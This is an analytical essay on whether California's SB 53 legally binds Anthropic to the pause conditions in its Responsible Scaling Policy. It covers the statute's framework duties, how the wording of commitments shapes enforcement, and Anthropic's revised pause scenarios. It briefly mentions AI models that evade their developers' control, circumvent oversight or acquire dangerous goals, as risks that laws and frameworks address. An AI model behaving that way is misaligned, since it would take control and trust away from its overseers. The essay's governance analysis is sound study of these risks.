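# Does California's SB 53 legally bind Anthropic to its own pause conditions?

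## What are SB 53, safety frameworks and pause conditions?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the catastrophic risks of the most advanced AI models. It requires the largest developers of these models to publish and comply with a safety framework, a document describing how they manage those risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Most of its provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). By then, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been voluntarily publishing a safety framework for more than two years. From the start, that framework named circumstances in which Anthropic would stop training a model or hold back its release.

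### Safety frameworks before the law

A safety framework sets out in advance what a developer will test its models for and how it will respond to the results. The developer names capabilities it considers dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models against those thresholds, usually during training and again before release. When a model comes near a threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards against misuse of the released product and tighter security around the model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. Many frameworks also state what the developer will do if these protections are not ready in time.

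METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September of that year. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the policy as a series of "technical and organizational protocols that we are unilaterally adopting". SB 53 later defined a framework in nearly the same words, but in 2023 no law required Anthropic to write the policy or follow it.

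Governments then encouraged other companies to do the same. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, agreed to publish such frameworks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The text they signed, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits each company to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below them. It calls these "voluntary commitments" and allows each company to change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory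 measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) included both. For Anthropic, METR used version 2.2 of the company's policy, which has since been replaced.

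### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, before SB 53, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before they began training a large model, including the ability to shut the whole system down. It would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have provided for outside auditors, created a state Board of Frontier Models, and let the Attorney General sue developers for court orders as well as money.

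Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not object to regulation itself, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", with "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors.

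He asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on what California should do. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill and offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". It recommended that the state draw on what companies already know about their own models and make them disclose enough for outsiders to check their claims. It also favoured public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

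The Assembly committee quoted an observation from the report about existing whistleblower laws that applies directly to pause conditions. These laws mostly protect employees who report a violation of law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any law, so an employee who reported the release might not be protected.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, adopted much of this. The legislature found that the major developers had already made voluntary frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted text. The bill made these frameworks compulsory for the largest developers but left the content mostly to them. Before passing the bill, the legislature removed a requirement for independent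 audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them, which was one of Newsom's main objections to SB 1047. In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected instead to the bill's focus on developers with at least $500 million in revenue. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. The bill Newsom signed differs from SB 1047 mainly in that it demands less of the companies it covers. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that SB 1047's shutdown requirement was dropped after critics called it technically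 infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

### Whom the law covers and what it requires

To set its scope, SB 53 first defines a foundation model as an AI model that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the result would be a frontier model, though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

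A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify as one. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework duty applies only to large frontier developers.

*Catastrophic risk* has a narrower meaning in the statute than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

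- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already public in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Anthropic has used the term for much larger harms. In version 1.0 of its RSP, Anthropic (2023) gave the examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. An event could easily be catastrophic under SB 53 and fall well short of those examples.

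Under SB 53, to *deploy* a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff. A company could therefore hold back deployment while its engineers used the model every day, but the law separately requires frameworks to cover internal use.

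Anthropic has spoken as though it is a large frontier developer. In its endorsement of the bill, Anthropic (2025) wrote that SB 53 governs systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", and the Assembly committee described the company in similar terms. Neither gave figures for training compute or revenue, which are the statute's criteria. When the law was new, it was less clear whether Anthropic met the compute threshold. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected the other major laboratories to follow soon. Anthropic has since published a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, which suggests it thinks the statute applies to it.

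The main duties under the statute do not all fall on the same companies.

| Duty | Who owes it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten listed topics. |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified model no later than its deployment; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. |
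| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. |
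| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act; large developers also run an anonymous internal channel. |

The statute also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks either. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

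### Pause conditions, promises and legal duties

A pause condition is a circumstance in which a developer says it will delay or stop training or deploying a model. For example, Anthropic originally committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for them.

Other companies set different conditions. In the versions of their frameworks that METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI said it would not deploy a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and it required safeguards during development only from a higher level, "Critical". Meta said it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Each of these conditions depends on a judgment, such as whether a risk is "sufficiently" small,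 which the company initially makes about its own product.

SB 53 lists ten topics for a developer's framework, and none of them is a pause condition. The closest is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer could describe that review without saying it would pause. If Anthropic has a legal duty to pause under SB 53, that duty has to come from something Anthropic itself wrote.

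We therefore need to distinguish four things that people often conflate when they call a commitment "binding". Suppose a developer publishes a commitment not to release a model until certain safeguards pass a test, then releases the model without running the test.

If the statement is only a promise, a developer that breaks it may lose customers and employees and face press coverage, but the statement alone gives the state no grounds to sue. The RSP began as this kind of promise, a "public commitment" that Anthropic made to no specific party.

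A developer has a legal duty when the law requires certain conduct, even if the developer would now prefer otherwise. A statute can create such a duty directly, as SB 1047 would have done by forbidding unreasonably risky releases. It can also create one indirectly, by requiring a company to follow a document it wrote itself. SB 53 works the second way, so the wording of the company's document matters as much as the wording of the Act.

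Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a capped civil penalty, which is money paid to the state after a court finds a breach, without a criminal conviction. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Paying the penalty does not by itself withdraw the model, so a developer that valued an early release highly enough could breach its framework, pay, and keep the model available.

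An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. In the example, a judge might order the developer to take the model down until the safeguards had passed. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for an injunction. SB 53's whistleblower part expressly lets an employee seek one against retaliation, but the remedy the law names for breaking a framework is a civil penalty. Whether a court could also order a halt under some other law is a separate question.

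In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic conflated some of these. It cited its RSP as an example of the practices the bill would formalize, and a few lines later said that all covered models "will be legally held to this standard". Anthropic was arguing for a bill the legislature had not yet passed, so its statement carries little weight as a reading of the statute. But Anthropic has told the public when it would pause, and California now requires it to comply with its own framework. Do those two facts together legally require Anthropic to pause when its conditions are met? If so, could the state force it to pause, or only make it pay a penalty?

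## What does it mean in law to comply with one's own framework?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (section 22757.12(a), in AGORA's copy of the Act). It also sets a civil penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (section 22757.15(a), reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

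A developer implements a framework by setting up what the document describes, such as a testing team or a committee that reviews releases. It complies by following the document each time a decision comes up. A company that set up the committee and then released a model without consulting it would have implemented its framework but failed to comply with it. The penalty provision mentions only failure to comply, so the Attorney General would have to treat never setting up the committee as a failure to comply too, which should not be difficult.

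The developer writes the framework it must comply with. No state agency approves that framework, and the Act contains no default text to replace a poor one. To decide whether a developer complied, a court would have to compare what the developer wrote with what it did.

### The ten topics

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The right-hand column of this table lists some choices the Act leaves to the developer.

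| Topic the framework must address | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
| 2. Defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie, and whether there are several tiers |
| 3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Which mitigations to use, and how much risk may remain |
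| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally | What counts as adequate, and what happens if the mitigations fall short |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Whom to invite, when, and what weight their findings carry |
| 6. Revisiting and updating the framework | What triggers an update |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | How strong an attacker the security must withstand |
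| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | What the response is, including whether to withdraw a model |
| 9. Internal governance to ensure that the company carries out these processes | Who makes the decisions, and who can overrule them |
| 10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | When, if ever, internal use must stop |

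The list does not require a pause condition or set a maximum level of risk. Before the final vote, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

The fourth topic comes closest to a pause condition, but it does not cover the decision to start or continue a training run. Two other topics matter before release, because a developer has unreleased weights to protect during training and may use one model internally to help build the next. Neither concerns whether to train. A developer could therefore cover all ten topics without saying when it would stop training.

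SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to include a clause about halting training, but a developer that included one would have to follow it. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and it defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing a model as well as from deploying it. A clause about halting training would fit that definition, and the penalty provision applies to the framework as a whole.

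A short document setting out weak protocols might well satisfy the Act, which specifies what the document must discuss but sets almost no minimum for how much safety it must deliver. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, goes further in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, arguing that nothing in the Act prevents a company from stating that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. This probably goes slightly too far. A page saying that the developer had no protocols would hardly be a set of "documented protocols", and the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish a "compliant document".

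### Three clauses and one release

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the developer releases the model although no outside laboratory has tested its safeguards. Whether the developer has complied with its framework depends on how it wrote the relevant clause.

Suppose a developer breaches this clause in its framework: "We will not deploy a model with this capability unless an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards." The Attorney General would need to prove that the model had the capability, that the developer deployed it, and that no outside laboratory had tested the safeguards. He would not need to prove that the safeguards were weak or that anyone was hurt.

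*"We aim to have an outside laboratory test the safeguards before we deploy."* A developer that deploys without this test has probably not breached its framework, because a developer can sincerely aim to do something and fail. The Attorney General might have a case if the developer had never contacted a laboratory or set aside any time for the test. Even then, the developer could argue that a statement of what it hopes to do is not a "protocol".

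Under the clause "We will deploy if we judge that the safeguards make the risk acceptably low," a company complies if its executives looked at the internal test results and concluded that the risk was low, even if most outside experts would have concluded the opposite. If nobody made a judgment, the Attorney General has a stronger argument. Read literally, the clause does not forbid deployment without a judgment, because it says "if" rather than "only if", but a court would probably read it as "only if". The case is harder if the executives signed a conclusion without reading the evidence. SB 53 does not require a developer's judgments to be reasonable, so the court would have to find that requirement in the company's own words.

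Real clauses often combine these forms. OpenAI says it will not deploy a "High" capability model until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. This condition starts like the first clause and ends like the third. A pause condition of this kind looks strict but would be difficult to enforce.

Researchers who compare frameworks have had to decide how strongly different wordings commit a company. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and ranked their strength from "must" down to "may". He counted plain present-tense statements, such as "we test every model before release", as full commitments because policy documents use the present tense to state standing practice. He treated every item in a list that began with "including" as part of the commitment, but treated items introduced by "for example" as illustrations that the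 company could drop without changing the rule. No court has to adopt these conventions, but a judge interpreting a framework would face the same questions.

### Intent, materiality and liberal construction

The text of the compliance duty does not require a breach to be intentional or material. On its face, a developer breaches its framework if an engineer forgets a test that the framework requires, even if nobody notices and the omission is too minor to matter.

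California's online privacy law limits a similar duty. A website operator that breaks its own posted privacy policy violates that law only if it does so "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially" (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22576*). SB 53's own rule against false statements also has limits for materiality and good faith. The legislature evidently knew how to add such limits, so their absence from the duty to comply is a good argument for reading that duty strictly. A court might still hesitate to penalize a trivial slip, but the Act ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation, so the court could impose a small one.

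*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which is mainly about the quality of the documents, notes that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as a violation of a provider's own framework.

The Act instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. This helps the Attorney General where the Act is ambiguous, for example over whether a company that never set up a promised committee has failed to "comply". It helps him less where a framework is ambiguous, because the instruction applies to "this act" and the framework is a private company's document. The Act's stated purposes also mainly concern disclosure. The legislature said it intended to "create more transparency", though it added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. A court could hardly rely on that language to read "we aim to" in a framework as "we will".

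### The incentive to write vaguely

The Attorney General can check a developer's conduct against each precise sentence in its framework, and an honest mistake may be enough to breach one. Vague sentences carry much less risk, so a lawyer advising a developer would have good reason to replace "will" with "aim to", numbers with adjectives, and outside tests with the company's own judgment. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) gives another reason for caution: developers must balance disclosure against the risk of revealing trade secrets, although the Act lets them redact those.

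Developers have been loosening their frameworks. Zhu found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. Google DeepMind had described one threshold for AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from 2020–2024 rates. A later version dropped the figure and replaced the dates with "historical rates". OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

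SB 53 may not be why developers weakened their commitments. Across the eight revisions that developers explained publicly, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them in revisions completed before the Act took effect, compared with 72 percent in those completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, and language models did much of the coding, with no second human coder to check it. But the weakening clearly began before developers had any penalty to avoid.

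Other rules also give developers reason to write detailed frameworks. Companies can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires frameworks that meet specified risk management criteria. A developer that wants to use one document in both jurisdictions needs to include more detail than California alone requires.

### What privacy policies can teach

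The closest American precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) enforcement of companies' privacy policies since the late 1990s, under its general power to act against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Solove and Hartzog (2014) examined 154 of the FTC's privacy complaints and found that 87 clearly relied on deception. Many of these were "broken promises" cases, in which a company had published a policy and then acted against it. Solove and Hartzog observed that finding a violation took little interpretation when the promise was explicit.

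One of these cases, against the drug company Eli Lilly, shows how a promise about procedure works. The company sent an email that accidentally disclosed personal information that 669 people had provided through its Prozac website. The FTC does not generally treat a leak as proof of a broken promise, and it based its complaint on the company's failure to train its staff, supervise an inexperienced employee, and test the program before sending the email. It also alleged that the company had violated some of its own written policies. SB 53's compliance duty works similarly. A developer can violate its framework even if no disaster results, and a disaster is not in itself proof of a violation.

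The FTC has not always insisted on the literal words of a promise. Toysmart, an online toy seller, promised never to sell its customers' personal information to a third party, then went bankrupt. When a bankruptcy order would have allowed a sale, Commissioner Swindle objected in a dissent that "'never' really means never".

SB 53 is stronger than the FTC's deception authority in two ways. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and that it was material, whereas California's Attorney General must show only that the developer did not follow its framework. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty for a first breach. Cooper, in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel*, argued that the FTC needed the power to levy penalties so that privacy promises would be "credible commitments" rather than "cheap talk". He also wanted the agency to signal reluctance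 to seek money from companies that had tried in good faith to make their claims clearer. He recognized that companies will make fewer clear promises if regulators punish those most readily.

SB 53 is much weaker than the FTC's authority in another way, because its compliance duty doesn't cover practices that a company's framework leaves out. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, and Solove and Hartzog describe how it used that power against poor data security, unfair design and retroactive policy changes. Over time, it could object to conduct that a company had never promised to avoid.

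Companies learned what the FTC expected mostly from settlements. According to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2013), more than fifteen years of enforcement had produced no meaningful body of court decisions. If California's Attorney General also settles most of his cases, developers may learn what "comply" means from those settlements, while questions about intent and materiality remain unresolved.

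### A law that sets the standard itself

California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have banned developers from releasing unreasonably risky models, and from using such models themselves for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. A developer's own policy would not have settled whether the risk was unreasonable. The executives who accepted a risk that most experts would have rejected complied with the third clause above under SB 53, but under SB 1047 a court could have found that they broke the law.

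SB 1047 also came closer to requiring a pause condition. The law firm Pillsbury noted that a developer's written protocol would have had to state the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. SB 53's ten topics don't include this. In 2025, New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but the final RAISE Act dropped it.

Supporters of SB 53's design reply that nobody yet knows enough to write the standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls this an "evidence dilemma." Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group and helped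 write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic.

Another argument for the design is that a court can tell far more easily whether an outside laboratory tested a model than whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. A company can also change its methods as the science improves without waiting for the legislature. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it made a different argument, that mandatory safeguards would stop rivals from rolling back their commitments to gain an edge, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. This is only partly true, because the Act requires every large developer to have commitments but does not require them to be equally demanding.

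The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that existing frameworks "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability". The legal duty under SB 53 varies with them. If two developers release equally dangerous models without outside testing, and only one had promised that testing in its framework, only that developer has breached its framework. The law therefore penalizes only the company that set itself the higher standard.

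Critics object to this more than to anything else in the Act. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes voluntary safety commitments as self-referential, because the laboratories define safety, evaluate whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results. SB 53 changes the last two steps somewhat, since a court can now check a company's conduct against its framework, but the company still defines safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that a developer that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a released model has no duty under the Act to mitigate it. The statute itself indeed imposes no such duty, although the developer would have one if its own framework promised mitigation. The group also points out that a company can discard an inconvenient commitment by publishing an updated policy.

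California could reduce the problem by requiring more detail. Ziosi and colleagues write that the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. The Act does not expressly authorize any agency to set that level of detail by regulation. Unless the legislature amends the Act, the Attorney General would have to argue, one developer at a time, that a framework lacked enough detail to count as a "compliant document".

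## When does Anthropic's own policy say it will pause?

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay AI development and deployment in two situations. Both concern models that could take over AI research or drastically speed it up, and both depend on what Anthropic's competitors are doing. Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was broader and applied regardless of what its competitors did.

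### The commitment from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic restated its 2023 commitment to pause in later versions of the RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic publicly commits not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, has the same sentence.

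Anthropic paired its capability thresholds with sets of safeguards that it called AI Safety Levels. It promised not to go ahead with a model until the matching safeguards were ready.

The word "acceptable" always gave the company some discretion, and version 2.0, from October 2024, gave it more. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance because it thought they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Instead, it would make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six.

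Anthropic had found the first version of its policy hard to follow exactly. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Had SB 53's compliance duty applied then, even the three-day delay might have been a breach.

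On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the rest continue without any, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic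 acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company therefore split its old commitment into the measures it planned to take regardless of its competitors and the stricter measures it thought the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals that it described as "not hard commitments".

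This reasoning supports making some promises conditional on what competitors do, but it is a weaker argument for dropping the promise before any competitor had forced the choice. A company that says in advance that it will not pause alone also gives its competitors less reason to think anyone will pause.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected mainly to Anthropic breaking its promise. He argued that people had relied on the earlier versions, and that abandoning them made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust Anthropic or coordinate with each other. He credited the company with announcing the change before it had to choose between its promise and its business. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the rewrite and joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued that specific commitments had been the wrong strategy and that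 aspirational goals were better.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was more favourable. It concluded that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI and Mowshowitz agree that Anthropic was right to be candid, but differ over how much damage the company did by making the promise and then withdrawing it.

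At least in version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic does not promise either to stop or to continue developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* went further than that text and reported that the company had said it would not stop in that situation.

### The three scenarios

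Anthropic's remaining pause conditions are in Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix has three scenarios, and Anthropic promises delay in the first two.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic says it will do | Does it promise delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. | Require a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", and delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this. | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
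| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments of the same kind. | Match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, as far as it can tell. | Yes, until it can match them. |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it. | No. It "will not necessarily delay". |

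In the first scenario, Anthropic has time to wait because no competitor is close behind. It has in effect promised to use its lead for safety work, but not to finish that work before going on. If it had a nine-month lead and needed six months to show that its model was safe, it would have to wait the six months. If it needed twelve months, it would have to wait only until it no longer considered its lead significant, and could then resume with the safety argument unfinished.

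The second scenario requires evidence that "all" competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards. If three rivals had such models and only two had strong safeguards, Anthropic's promise to delay would not apply.

Neither scenario covers the race that Anthropic described when it rewrote the policy, in which a rival has an equally powerful model and weak safeguards. For that case, Anthropic promises that if it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because others pose the same risk anyway, it will publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and governments. If that justification plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report, but their approval doesn't require anyone to pause.

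Anthropic also does not promise a delay for a model that is dangerous in some other way but not "highly capable". One of the policy's other thresholds covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it will apply protections to these models at least as strong as those it uses for less dangerous ones. Under version 2.2, the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards covered any model capable of causing catastrophic harm.

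In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic added that the scenarios do not prevent it from pausing at other times, and that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in those cases too if doing so would make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. As a legal commitment, the sentence would require very little, because Anthropic would meet it if its executives seriously discussed a pause, even briefly, and decided against it.

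### What makes a model "highly capable"

Both promises of delay depend on the term "highly capable". Under version 3.4, a model counts as highly capable once Anthropic decides that it has reached the policy's threshold for "automated AI R&D". A model can cross that threshold in two ways.

The first way is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times a competitive cost.

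The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. It compares this with two baselines, both without significant AI contributions to the research: the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

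Doubling the rate of progress means getting two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Because progress compounds, two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and Anthropic would need to see roughly that in a single year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily be enough, since doubling the input does not always double the progress.

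Anthropic has changed this definition more than once. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at 2018–2024 rates into one. In version 3.1, the company specified that it meant progress in capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In version 3.4, it addressed a case in which a shortage of computing power would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools double that reduced rate and so restore the old one. Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed in this case, because the trend might continue at the same pace. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

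So far, Anthropic has concluded that its models fall short. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It also found that the model's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research was in line with current trends, and reported that outside testing by METR was consistent with this.

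In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing a METR report published a few days earlier. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. These numbers look close to the doubling in the definition, but they may compare Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI tools. If so, they do not show whether overall capabilities are improving at twice the old rate, which is the test in version 3.4. The dispute shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the baseline, which Anthropic chooses.

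### Who decides

Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, whether its own evidence about competitors is "clear", whether its safety argument is "strong", and whether it still has a significant lead. It concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment".

The industry-wide recommendations describe what a strong argument should show for a highly capable model. The developer should show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights, and that the same is true of malicious insiders with full access, including the chief executive. It should also show that the model has not acquired dangerous goals in training, or is unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe on its own. This is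 a high standard, but in the first scenario Anthropic promises only an argument "along the lines of" these recommendations.

Anthropic writes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like, and that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. But under its own policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about a risk assessment and any plans that follow from it. The officer, who is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, also interprets it when its meaning is unclear.

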